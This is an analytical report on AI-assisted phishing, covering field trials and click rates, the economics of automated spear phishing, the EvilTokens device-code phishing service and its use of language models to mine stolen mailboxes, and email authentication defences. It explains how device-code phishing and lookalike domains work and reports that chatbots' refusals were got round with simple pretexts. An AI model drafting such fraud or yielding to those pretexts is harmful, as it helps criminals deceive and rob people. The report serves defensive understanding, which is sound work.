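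The search found something about 4,010 of the 7,741 staff. Of these, 3,310 got automated spear phishing and 600 got generic phishing. The other 100 got messages that a senior researcher wrote by hand, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. The search found nothing about the remaining 3,731 staff, who all got generic phishing. Half of the generic emails were a password-reset message adapted from earlier training, and half were a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

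| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Share of delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated spear phishing | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Hand-written spear phishing | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI-written generic phishing | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Hand-written generic phishing | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper's 10.0% click rate for automated spear phishing is based on the number of emails sent, whereas its other click rates are based on the number delivered. Using the number delivered for the automated emails too makes their click rate slightly higher than 10.0%.

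The hand-written emails clearly beat the automated ones, but the margin is uncertain. Only 99 hand-written emails were delivered, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, and one expert wrote them all. Czybik and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound for better models, which seems unjustified because an agent can read far more than a person can in five minutes.

The university exempted the emails from its spam filter, so the trial measured how people respond to phishing that reaches them. In a separate check, the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails, which suggests that it would not have blocked them for their wording. But filters also use the sender's reputation, and a criminal's new domains may soon lose theirs.

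### Why one trial found 54% and the other 10%

The volunteers had signed up for emails that matched their interests and were presumably expecting them. The staff had not asked for any emails, and a week before the phishing began they received training material, a warning that simulated phishing was coming and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked more often without such a warning.

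The trials also used different models. One used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best available in 2024, while the staff trial used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Czybik and colleagues chose local models because they assumed a criminal would avoid commercial services for fear of discovery, and because the university's privacy rules required it. In a small side test with people who had consented, ChatGPT produced better profiles. Both trials' models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably confuse fewer targets with other people and write better emails.

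The generic emails give a rough idea of how much the audience mattered. The volunteers clicked on ordinary spam about three times as often as the staff clicked on generic phishing (12% compared with 4%). If the volunteers were three times as likely to click on any email, the staff's 10% would correspond to about 30% among the volunteers. The remaining gap could come from better models and starting information, or from chance in groups of about 25. This is only a guess, because the two trials used different generic emails.

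The staff trial is probably the better guide to a real campaign because the staff, like real victims, hadn't volunteered. But the staff had been warned the week before, so real victims might click more often.

### How much the research itself adds

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization "almost triples" the click rate. But most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing, and those people turned out to click less. A fairer comparison group is the 600 people who got generic phishing even though the search had found public information about them.

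| Recipients | Automated spear phishing | AI-written generic | Hand-written generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With public information | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 6.8% (18 of 264) | 4.9% (14 of 283) |
| Without public information | None sent | 3.2% (47 of 1,471) | 4.0% (65 of 1,635) |

Among people with public information, automated spear phishing got 1.5 times as many clicks as the AI-written generic email and 2.1 times as many as the hand-written one. People without public information may include some who had left the university or rarely read their email, which would lower click rates for the generic emails regardless of the message. Even these smaller multiples are uncertain, because they depend on 32 clicks on generic phishing emails. If the personalized and generic AI emails had been equally effective, chance would have produced a gap this large about 6% of the time.

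The emails also used different pretexts. Staff had seen password-reset phishing in two training campaigns in 2024, while the automated emails were mostly conference invitations, seminar announcements and offers of collaboration. Some of the extra clicks may have been due to the unfamiliar pretexts rather than the personal details.

Surveys avoid this problem because the same person can judge several versions, but they record only what people think they would do. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues had two commercial models write emails to 60 people, with and without web search, and showed each person the emails written for them. With search, the share who said they would click rose from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o and from about 22% to 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's headline figure of 46.67% is the highest result among seven versions, which differed in model, purpose and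 supposed sender as well as in the use of search. That figure is the share of people who said they would click (28 of 60), although the paper's summary calls it an increase in the click rate.

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested phishing emails with four levels of detail about the recipient. They asked 180 American workers for their job, duties, a colleague's name and a shared project, and had GPT-4o write eight phishing emails to each of them. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace, and the most detailed used everything. Each increase in level raised the odds that someone would say they'd click by 28%. For example, if 20% said they'd click on the least detailed email, about 34% would say so for the most detailed one. As detail increased, people who said they wouldn't click also became less likely to report the email and more likely just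 to delete it, which gives an employer less warning of an attack.

These three studies have different weaknesses, but all are consistent with personal details raising clicks by roughly 25% to 100%. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an older experiment with a much larger effect, in which knowledge of a target's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. Knowing who a target's friends are may help a fraudster more than knowing the job titles and research interests that agents mostly found in the three studies.

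The quality of the writing seems to matter less. In the staff trial, GPT-4o's generic email did no better than the one written by a person. Czybik and colleagues also summarize three large trials of generic AI phishing. For *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (2025), Weinz, Zannone and colleagues emailed 36,699 people in organisations of different sizes. Click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and the AI emails sometimes did better than conventional phishing. In Nathan Sniegowski's trial, with 23,743 recipients, AI emails often seemed more credible because they suited their context. In the third trial, at a large university, AI emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation were as effective as those written by communications professionals, according to *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026).

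These trials show that a criminal who writes badly can now send phishing emails as good as a professional's. But professionals could already write one good email and send it to 10,000 people, so an agent is most useful when every recipient needs a different message.

### When the research is wrong

Research can also make a message worse. For *Artificial Scams*, Manuela Maroni, a master's student at the Polytechnic University of Milan, built a system that starts from an email address and looks for the owner's social media accounts. In tests on people whose details were already known, the system picked the right name only half the time. Maroni then sent the system's personalized emails to 28 students and a generic phishing email to 28 others. Eight students (28.6%) clicked on the personalized emails, and one (3.6%) clicked on the generic email.

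The comparison between the two groups is weak because the students in the first had signed up through a form, while those in the second came from a list supplied by the university's IT department and got their email about three weeks later.

| Personalized email | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right name | 8 of 23 | 34.8% |
| Wrong name | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| Topic that suited the student | 7 of 14 | 50% |
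| Unsuitable or general topic | 1 of 14 | 7.1% |

Two students wrote back to point out mistakes, one about a name and one about a supposed interest, but five people are too few to show that a wrong name always ruins the attempt. The workers surveyed by Francia and colleagues also became suspicious when details in an email were wrong, vague or out of place. Charity posts tailored to the wrong reader had a similar weakness.

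A factual mistake about the recipient does less harm to a fraudster than to the library. If the library congratulates Maria Keller on somebody else's bridge, it damages its reputation with a neighbour. A fraudster who makes the same mistake loses one recipient out of thousands, although that recipient may spot the forgery and warn colleagues.

### Why more public information did not bring more clicks

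Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of automated spear phishing into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile the model had written about each person. People with long profiles clicked on only 6.3% of the emails they received, compared with 12.7% for people with short profiles and 12.1% for people with medium ones. The researchers had expected people with a lot of public information to be the easiest to deceive.

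People with long profiles don't seem to be more careful about phishing in general. Across the two generic emails, 5.5% of them clicked, compared with 6.6% of people with medium profiles and 5.5% of people with short ones. Each figure represents only 10 to 12 clicks, too few to rule out a real difference. As they stand, the figures suggest that research more than doubled clicks among people with short profiles and added almost none among people with long ones.

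The paper attributes the drop in clicks to the models handling long profiles badly. According to the paper, models repeated the facts when they had only a few, but rephrased them, left some out and drifted to other subjects when they had many. The team's measurements fit this explanation, but some of the differences are tiny. The typical email to someone with a long profile reused 17% of the profile's words, compared with 18% in the other groups, a difference that can hardly explain why clicks halved.

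The recipients' jobs may be a better explanation. The people with the longest profiles were probably established academics, who get so many real conference invitations that they ignore most of them. Profile length also measures how much the model wrote, which is not quite the same as how much public information was available. Some profiles combined details about people with similar names, and longer profiles may have contained more of these errors. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a stronger model might remove the effect altogether.

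More information about a target also has diminishing returns. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had models write phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people, but did not send them. After about ten posts, each additional one added little. The emails used only one or two real details about the person, and the models made up most of the other names and places. Even so, raters found the emails less suspicious than real phishing. A single correct detail may be enough to make the rest of a message believable.

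If so, people cannot protect themselves much by shortening their public profiles, since a job title and a department are enough for an agent to write one good sentence. The agent cannot write that sentence for people with no public information, who made up 48% of the staff in Braunschweig.

All three trials that sent researched emails took place among university staff and students. Universities often publish these people's names, projects and addresses. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, at most 12% of academic researchers said that an email contained nothing accurate about them. Among people with other jobs, the share was as high as 41%, even when the model had searched the web. An agent would probably find less about the staff of a bakery chain, and the click rates from universities may not apply elsewhere.

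### Clicks per hour and per dollar

The hand-written emails in the staff trial were more than twice as effective as the automated ones, but each took a specialist seven minutes. The table compares the two for 1,000 delivered emails.

| Email | Clicks | Human labour per 1,000 | Computing and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written spear phishing | 242 | 117 hours | None |
| Automated spear phishing | 104 | Almost none | $30 to $45 |
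| Generic phishing | 37 to 41 | Minutes, for one text | Almost none |

The cost of the automated emails is a range because the paper gives two inconsistent figures. Its detailed account lists $20 for searches and about $100 for 50 hours on a rented graphics processor, which comes to about $120 for 4,010 emails, or the advertised 3 cents each. Its introduction gives a budget of $150 for 3,310 people, or 4.5 cents each. The difference matters little in practice, since a click costs less than 50 cents either way. Costs were similar for other teams that used commercial models. Kim and colleagues paid 2.7 to 3.9 cents per email, and Heiding and colleagues paid about 4 cents.

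Heiding and colleagues put the average hourly wage at $34.55 in the United States and $2.25 worldwide. At the American wage, 117 hours of human research and writing cost about $4,000, or nearly $17 a click. Even at the worldwide average, a click costs about $1.08, more than twice as much as one from an automated email.

A criminal who doesn't care who the victims are can therefore make up for weaker emails by sending more of them. At these rates, automated emails to about 2,300 people would cost roughly $70 to $105 and get as many clicks as hand-written emails to 1,000. Emailing more people doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular finance director's password, and in the staff trial, recipients were more likely to respond to emails written by a human.

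Personalization also matters less when a criminal can email many people and needs only one of them to click. In an office of 30 people who each decide independently, generic phishing with a 4% click rate gets at least one click 71% of the time, and automated spear phishing with a 10.4% rate does so 96% of the time. In an organisation of 100, even generic phishing succeeds 98% of the time, so research on each person adds little unless it also helps the emails avoid filters and reports from staff.

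### A click is not yet a loss

None of these trials measured whether the emails would have got criminals the passwords, data or money they want. The links led to an explanation or a training page, so it is unknown how many people who clicked would have entered a password. In a real attack, they might have noticed a strange web address, or a second login check might have made the password useless.

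Some people click even though they are suspicious. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 13% said they would click on a web-researched email despite doubting it was genuine. In Braunschweig, a few of the staff who clicked on automated emails later answered a questionnaire, and they tended to say they had suspected something was wrong but clicked out of curiosity. Click rates count these people as victims, although some would have gone no further. They also leave out business email compromise that works without a link.

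Heiding and colleagues estimated a phishing email's average earnings by multiplying the payoff from a victim by the chance of a click and the chance that a click leads to a payoff. They set the payoff at $136. Because nobody had measured how often phishing clicks lead to a payoff, they used rates from legitimate online marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to the desired action, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. At the median rate, an automated email with a 54% click rate would earn $1.72 on average.

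The same calculation gives a much smaller return for the staff trial. Of 1,000 people who received an automated email, 104 clicked. At the median rate, two or three of them would become victims and lose about $330 in total. At the lowest rate there would usually be one victim or none, and at the highest about eight. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the rate for phishing could be higher, because someone who believed the email may also believe the website, or lower, because some people realise their mistake after they click.

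Heiding and colleagues' conclusion that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on questionable assumptions about labour. Their model counts 15 minutes of labour for every ordinary spam email and 30 minutes for every email by an expert, even though everyone in each group got the same text. Real spammers don't spend 15 minutes on each recipient. The model also uses the 54% click rate. They estimate that developing an automated system would cost $16,120 and that a criminal on the worldwide average wage would need to email 9,878 people to recover this at the median rate. With the 10.4% click rate of the staff trial, the number rises to about 66,000.

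A simpler comparison uses the staff who had public information available and assumes no labour costs for either kind of email. At the median rate, generic phishing would earn about 18 cents per recipient after domain costs, and automated spear phishing about 28 cents after domain and AI costs. Research on each target would raise a criminal's profit by about 60% before development costs, which is a good reason to adopt it but far less than a fiftyfold increase.

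An average payoff of $136 is also a poor measure of the worst cases. In 2016, a spear phishing email gave attackers access to the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. They wanted information and disruption, not money. Heiding and colleagues leave such attacks out of their model because nobody can put a sensible price on them. Half an hour of human work would have done little to deter attackers from a target like him.

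## What criminals actually send

The trials show how well AI-written phishing works when researchers send it, but not how many criminals use it. Sceptics think criminals mainly use AI to send more of the old frauds in better English. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress thinks personalised fraud is already an industry, because it has seen criminals combine AI-written text with automated workflows and sell the result by subscription.

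A security company that reads a fraudulent email can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. AI companies can see when a customer asks for such an email, but they seldom learn whether the customer sent it or whether anybody fell for it.

### How much malicious mail AI writes

*Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025) gives the first large estimate. Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to analyze hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails it had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

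Nothing in an email reliably shows whether a person or a model wrote it. The researchers therefore used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a dividing line. People almost certainly wrote the earlier emails, so any that a detector marked as AI-written counted as false alarms. To test how well the detectors recognised AI text, the researchers also generated emails with language models. All three detectors they ran showed a steady rise in AI writing after ChatGPT's release.

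Using the most precise detector, researchers estimated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* links the lower figure to how narrowly such fraud is targeted, since it typically asks one senior person for a payment. Length may also matter, because when an email only asks whether the finance director is at her desk, a model can't improve it much and a detector has little text to judge.

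The emails that the detector attributed to AI were more formal, had fewer grammatical errors and used more sophisticated language than the rest, but they were not significantly more urgent. Some were reworded versions of one another, and Barracuda guesses that the senders were testing which wording got past filters and drew clicks, as marketers do. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to reduce errors "rather than altering attack strategies".

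That supports the view that AI adds volume and polish, but the evidence is incomplete. Urgency is only one tactic, and neither grammar nor formality shows how much the sender knew about the recipient. A detector also cannot distinguish between an email written by an agent that researched its target and one that a person copied from a chatbot.

### Why the 51% is uncertain

The share of emails that a detector flags differs from the share that AI wrote. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If it flags 510 of 1,000 spam emails, AI wrote about 633 of the 1,000.

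The false alarm rate is the less certain part of such a calculation, because the researchers could measure it only on emails from before ChatGPT. People have since read a great deal of AI prose and may have picked up its habits. If the detector now wrongly flagged 10% of human emails, the estimate for spam would fall only from 633 to 586 emails in 1,000. For business email compromise, where the detector might flag 140 emails in 1,000, the estimate would fall from 165 to 57. The finding that AI writes about half of spam is therefore much more robust than the 14% figure for business email compromise.

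Even if half of spam is AI-written, fewer than half of spammers may use AI, because one spammer who has a model reword an advertisement 500 times adds 500 AI-written emails to the count.

The sample contains only mail that one company's products caught, mostly addressed to people in countries where English is widely spoken. If well-written fraud gets past the filters more often, the sample will contain too little of it, and the true share for business email compromise could be higher. The figures stop in April 2025, when both were still rising.

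### What 2.9 million phishing emails ask for

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what the messages contain because it uses a newer and larger collection. It covers 3.8 million suspected phishing emails collected from June 2025 to June 2026. Members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition, submitted these emails for the group to check. Removing duplicates and incomplete messages left 2.9 million.

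GPT-5.1 classified each email by its theme, the action it requested and the organisation it impersonated. Two security researchers independently labelled a random sample of 1,000 emails, and the model's labels matched almost all of those the researchers agreed on.

No single theme dominates. Promotions make up 21.3% of the emails, invoices 16.2%, account warnings 12.9%, romance 11.9% and rewards 9.9%. The requested action varies much less. 73% of the emails ask the reader to open a link, though some themes depend on a different action.

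| Theme | Share of all emails | Most common request |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | 16.2% | Phone or send a message (59%) |
| Romance | 11.9% | Open a link (94%) |
| Extortion | 0.7% | Pay in cryptocurrency (51%) |
| Request from a colleague | 0.2% | Reply by email (60%) |

Almost two thirds of the emails pose as a company. PayPal is the most popular choice, with 8.2% of those.

The phone calls are a real change of tactics. In an older archive that Park and colleagues used for comparison, the share of invoice emails that asked the reader to phone or message someone rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Most of the shift came in the last year, when the share that relied on a link fell from 54.1% to 33.6%. The change is odd in an age of automation, because a fraud that ends on the telephone needs more human labour than one that ends on a website, unless software answers the calls.

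Park and colleagues did not measure how many of the emails AI wrote or how many were personalised. Some of the emails look mass-produced by older methods that don't need a language model, although one could have written them. Several extortion emails had subject lines that differed only in punctuation, and some messages with an attached PDF contained only the recipient's name. Nearly two thirds of all the PDFs were fake invoices in the name of a well-known company, with a phone number to call.

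The one rough count of personalisation comes from Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, who compared their AI-written emails with about 4,000 real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG). Only 8.6% of the real emails scored as personalised.

Both collections probably contain too few of the most convincing fraudulent emails. People report the emails they recognise as phishing, so a message that fools its reader may never reach the APWG. The share of emails that imitate a colleague's request, 0.2%, is also a poor guide to losses, because one such email can cost a company more than thousands of false prize notices. Only 215 of the 2,539 cryptocurrency addresses in the collection received money, a total of $415,000.

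### What EvilTokens sold

The best evidence for an industry of personalised fraud is EvilTokens, a service that criminals have been able to rent through Telegram since February 2026. It specialises in device code phishing.

Televisions and printers have no convenient keyboard, so Microsoft lets people log in to them by typing a short code into a web page on another device. In device code phishing, a criminal requests such a code and emails the victim a reason to enter it. The victim types it into Microsoft's real page and completes the usual security checks. Microsoft then gives the criminal's device access to the account, without the criminal ever learning the password.

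Each code expires after 15 minutes, so many attempts used to fail because the victim opened the email too late. EvilTokens requests the code only after the victim opens its page.

Huntress puts the price of EvilTokens at about $1,500 plus a $500 maintenance fee, which is charged monthly according to *What is EvilTokens?* (Morag, 2026). Three months of use would therefore cost about $3,000, compared with the $16,120 that Heiding and colleagues estimated for developing an automated phishing system. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) mentions subscriptions from $600.

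The package resembles the sales software that legitimate companies buy. mnemonic's *EvilTokens* lists tools for sending mail to businesses, an order history, customer support and rewards for referring other customers. Huntress' chief executive, Kyle Hanslovan, told Axios that such automation "democratizes access to anybody". But phishing kits made crime easier for beginners long before language models did, so the subscription is not evidence of AI.

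### What grew by 1,380%

The figure most often associated with EvilTokens comes from Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing*. Device code phishing against the organisations that Huntress protects rose by 1,380%, or nearly 15-fold, between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. If Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold, because the second period was two months shorter.

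The figure covers every criminal who used the method. SC Media misreports it as growth in EvilTokens' own attacks, "largely due to the integration of artificial intelligence". Paubox, a company that sells email security, says EvilTokens launched in mid-February 2026, so it had no attacks in 2025 to compare with. The percentage also doesn't show the starting point, which was presumably low. A rise from 25 incidents to 370 would also be a 1,380% increase. Paubox adds that more than half of the incidents came from two waves, so a few criminals may account for much of the increase.

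Other companies counted different things. Push Security tracked phishing pages, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2026) counted attacks, and Proofpoint looked at rival kits that resembled EvilTokens.

| Company | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Huntress | 1,380% increase | Device code phishing at organisations it protects |
| Huntress | 344 in 16 days | Organisations affected by one wave of EvilTokens |
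| Push Security | 37.5-fold increase | Device code phishing pages it detected |
| Barracuda | Over 7 million in about a month | Attacks it detected, largely from EvilTokens |
| Proofpoint | About seven in ten days | Nearly identical kits in use |

Morag rightly warns against adding such figures together, but the figures all show that device code phishing went from rare to common within a few months. Most organisations still escaped the wave that Huntress measured. Its 344 victims were roughly one in 175 of the more than 60,000 customer environments for which Huntress later blocked the attackers' infrastructure.

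### Whether AI wrote the emails

Microsoft investigated a campaign that matches EvilTokens and says that generative AI wrote emails suited to each victim's job, with subjects including invoices, manufacturing and requests for proposals. Microsoft does not explain how it determined that a model wrote them. EvilTokens' advertisements on Telegram also offer AI for tailoring emails, but a criminal's advertisement is hardly reliable, and Morag notes that some of the newer functions are only the operators' claims.

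Huntress found no two identical emails across the 344 organisations and inferred that AI had personalised them. But a message can be unique without being personal, since any mail merge produces letters that differ from one another. Huntress also describes construction bids with real company names, which are better evidence of personalisation.

Cisco Talos, a security research group, recovered two emails sent by users of ARToken, a service that shares much of its design with EvilTokens. The emails were nearly identical and went out four minutes apart, with short random strings that made each copy unique. But they were also well targeted. The sender posed as an accounts employee at a Wisconsin contractor and asked one of its real customers, a life-sciences company, about unpaid invoices. Anyone who knew that the two firms did business could have written the emails without AI.

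Microsoft attributes the campaign's unusually high success rate to automation and the freshly generated codes, both of which would have helped badly written emails as well. Tailored emails may also have helped EvilTokens' customers.

### Research after the break-in

There is stronger evidence that criminals use AI once they are inside an account, because investigators have identified which models were used and for what, instead of guessing from the style of an email. According to Talos's summary of an investigation by the security company Sekoia, EvilTokens used Meta's Llama models to assess the financial value of a stolen mailbox and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to translate the emails. The system produced three possible frauds for each mailbox.

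For example, the bookkeeper of a bakery chain might get an email about a waiting document and enter a code to open it. The software could then find an unpaid £18,000 flour bill in her mailbox, see who approves payments, and draft a note in her style that gives new bank details for the mill. The note would come from her real account. Jamie Levy of Huntress says this work used to take a skilled person hours and now takes minutes.

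In the academic trials, agents researched every target before sending anything. EvilTokens' customers can instead email many people without researching them, then research only those who fall for it. Microsoft observed that the attackers compromised many accounts but then concentrated on people in financial, executive or administrative roles. This makes economic sense, and a compromised mailbox is also a far better source than a web search. Attackers can read in it which bill is due on Friday and how the account's owner and a correspondent sign off their emails to each other.

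This partly reconciles the two views. An industry does exist, with suppliers, subscriptions and customer support, and AI appears to do some of its most skilled work. But the first email can still be ordinary. Microsoft's examples from the same campaign include a warning about an expiring password, one of the oldest phishing tricks. None of these counts measures how much money the criminals stole.

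### What AI companies have caught

An AI company can confirm that a criminal used its model because it holds a record of the conversation. In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a Telegram bot that offered Claude and other models to people running romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month and advertised Claude's emotional intelligence. Another criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations. As with EvilTokens, the research on each victim came after the break-in, when the criminal had Claude read the organisations' financial records to help set the ransom and write the demands.

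Government hackers also use chatbots to write the first email. Google reported in November 2025 that APT42, a group linked to Iran's government, had posed as staff of well-known think tanks in phishing material written with Gemini. A month earlier, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to China that used ChatGPT to prepare phishing emails in several languages. OpenAI concluded that such users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to recognise scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them.

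Microsoft had less direct evidence of AI use in a case it published in September 2025. A phishing email carried a file with code disguised as business vocabulary. Using its own AI tool, Microsoft inferred that a person was unlikely to have written code so elaborate and wordy. Like the Barracuda study, this inference relies on style, but of code instead of prose.

Each of these companies decides which cases to publish and sees only its own users. Their reports show that criminals use commercial models for fraud, but not what share of fraud involves AI.

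### Official warnings in late 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Its statement covers cyberattacks of every kind, so it is weak evidence of how many emails AI wrote. It is consistent with the email studies, which also found more crimes of familiar kinds.

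In October 2026, the FBI warned that fraudsters were using the names and logos of midterm candidates to collect donations, sell merchandise that never arrives and steal personal data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*). Some offer shares in a "campaign pool" that supposedly pays out if the candidate wins. Others tell recipients they aren't registered to vote and link to a fake registration page.

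The FBI says that fraudsters use AI to make convincing voices, pictures and written messages, but it gives no number of cases, and much of its wording is about what scammers "could" do. It issued a similar warning before the 2024 election. A false campaign appeal needs very little AI because a fraudster can copy a real one, and real appeals already come from strangers, demand money by midnight and link to an unfamiliar website.

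### Refusals, monitoring and bans

AI companies try to prevent this by training their models to refuse requests to help with fraud and by running separate programs that check conversations for signs of abuse. Their investigators also look into suspicious accounts, ban them, and often share what they learn with other companies and the police.

Refusals work best when the request is openly criminal, but a great deal of phishing is requested in innocent terms. A supplier and a fraudster can both ask for the same polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. Only the bank details and the sender's identity differ, and the prompt may include neither. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest businesses that need these emails.

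Monitoring can catch some of what refusals miss, because it covers an account's behaviour over time. One invoice reminder isn't suspicious, but an account that writes 300 in a day for 80 unrelated companies deserves a closer look. With an agent, the provider may also see it searching for each recipient and sending the mail. But a ban comes after some of the emails have gone out, and the user can open a new account or buy access from someone else. According to CyberScoop, the British agency found attackers using illicitly resold access to models.

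### The Reuters test with older volunteers

Reuters tested whether chatbots would refuse to write phishing emails in *We set out to craft the perfect phishing scam. Major AI chatbots were happy to help* (2025). Reporters working with Fred Heiding, who led the trial with 101 volunteers, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI for emails that would deceive older people. Some refused at first, but a simple pretext was often enough to make them comply.

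Reuters and Heiding then sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked. Five of the nine emails drew clicks, two of them written by Grok, two by Meta AI and one by Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails from ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

The test was too small to rank the chatbots. If each email went to about 12 people and all nine were equally good, each one would have about a one in four chance of getting no clicks. The test also had no human-written email for comparison, so it doesn't show whether AI made the fraud more effective. It does show that in 2025 the refusals of major chatbots were easy to get round, and that some older people clicked on the resulting emails. The companies have since replaced those models, and the newer ones may refuse more consistently.

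People who had been forced to work in Southeast Asian scam compounds told Reuters they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate and to write believable replies to their victims. An AI email agent automates much of what these workers did by hand.

### Why open models limit these measures

All of these safeguards depend on a company controlling the criminal's access to the model. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, where no provider can see the requests or close an account. A user can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer can't recall the model's files once they are public.

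Some criminals run open models through a hosting company, which can monitor them and cut them off, much as OpenAI can. EvilTokens, for example, ran its Llama models through Groq, according to Talos. But a service that loses its host can move to another one, or rent a graphics processor and run the models itself.

Keeping the newest models from criminals would do little to stop phishing, because phishing emails are easy to write. Axios notes that cybercriminals are making gains even though they generally lack the money and computing power for the most advanced systems. Czybik and colleagues used models small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and a tenth of their recipients clicked. Better safeguards on commercial models could matter more for harder tasks, such as running a whole campaign without supervision or finding the one valuable exchange in 40,000 stolen emails. Open models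 are some months behind the best commercial ones on these tasks, so the safeguards may give defenders some time.

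## Which defences still protect recipients

AI companies can't keep open models from criminals, so recipients need defences that work however well an email is written. Spelling mistakes and clumsy phrases used to give many frauds away, and some filters and much advice relied on them. Agents don't make these mistakes, but many other defences never depended on them, because they check the server that sent a message, the website that wants a password or the bank account that will receive a payment. Martin Shelton, who teaches journalists about digital security, accepts in Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* that AI can make phishing more effective, but writes that the core defences still apply.

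### How a server checks who sent a message

Receiving servers use three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, to catch forged "From" lines. All three rely on records that a domain's owner publishes in the domain name system.

Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the sending server is on the list for the domain in the message's return address. But the return address is separate from the "From" line, and readers rarely see it. A fraudster can put their own domain in the return address, pass SPF and still show a bank's address in the "From" line.

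With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server digitally signs the message text and some of the header lines with a private key, and the owner of the signing domain publishes the matching public key. The receiving server uses the public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the signed parts in transit. But the signing domain can differ from the one in the "From" line.

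A message passes DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) if it passes SPF or DKIM with a domain that matches the one in the "From" line, which the reader sees. The domain's owner publishes a policy asking receivers to take no special action on messages that fail ("none"), treat them as suspicious ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). Receivers can send the owner reports of who has been using the domain's name.

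A domain whose policy is "none" gets these reports but little protection. Some owners keep this policy because a strict one can block genuine mail. A forwarded message usually comes from a server that is not on the original sender's SPF list, and a mailing list that adds a line at the bottom of a message breaks its DKIM signature.

### What a lookalike domain passes

Suppose the bakery chain buys its flour from a mill with the domain hartmill.example. A fraudster who wants to tell the bakery's bookkeeper that the mill has changed banks can forge the mill's domain or, for about $10 a year, register a similar one such as hartmill-accounts.example.

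| Check | Forged message from hartmill.example | Message from hartmill-accounts.example |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Fails, because the fraudster's server is not on the mill's list | Passes, because the fraudster wrote the list |
| DKIM | Fails, because the fraudster lacks the mill's private key | Passes, because the fraudster created the key |
| DMARC | Fails, and the mill's policy applies | Passes |

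The lookalike message correctly passes all three checks because it did come from hartmill-accounts.example. The checks don't establish who owns that domain or whether the mill has changed banks. The bookkeeper may not see the domain, since many phones show only the sender's name, and the fraudster can set that name to the mill's.

A message from a hacked account also passes. EvilTokens' customers get into real mailboxes, so they can write to the owner's colleagues and suppliers from a domain with a long, clean record.

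Authentication is still useful, however an email is worded, because it takes away the easiest way to impersonate a company. A fraudster who can't use the company's domain has to hack an account or use a new domain, which receivers distrust.

### Rules for bulk senders

Many senders neglected these checks until the largest providers of personal mailboxes began to require them.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
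|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Mail covered | To personal Gmail accounts | To Yahoo's consumer accounts | To Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live accounts |
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages a day | No published number | Over 5,000 messages a day |
| Authentication | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.3% | Below 0.3% | No published limit |
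| Unsubscribing | One click for marketing mail, honoured within two days | One click for marketing mail, honoured within two days | Working link recommended |

All three accept a DMARC policy of "none", so a sender can comply without asking anyone to block forgeries of its domain. One-click unsubscribe uses a hidden line in the message that gives the reader's mail program the address for opt-out requests. The reader can then opt out by pressing a button in the program, without visiting the sender's website. Two days is also much faster than the ten business days American law allows.

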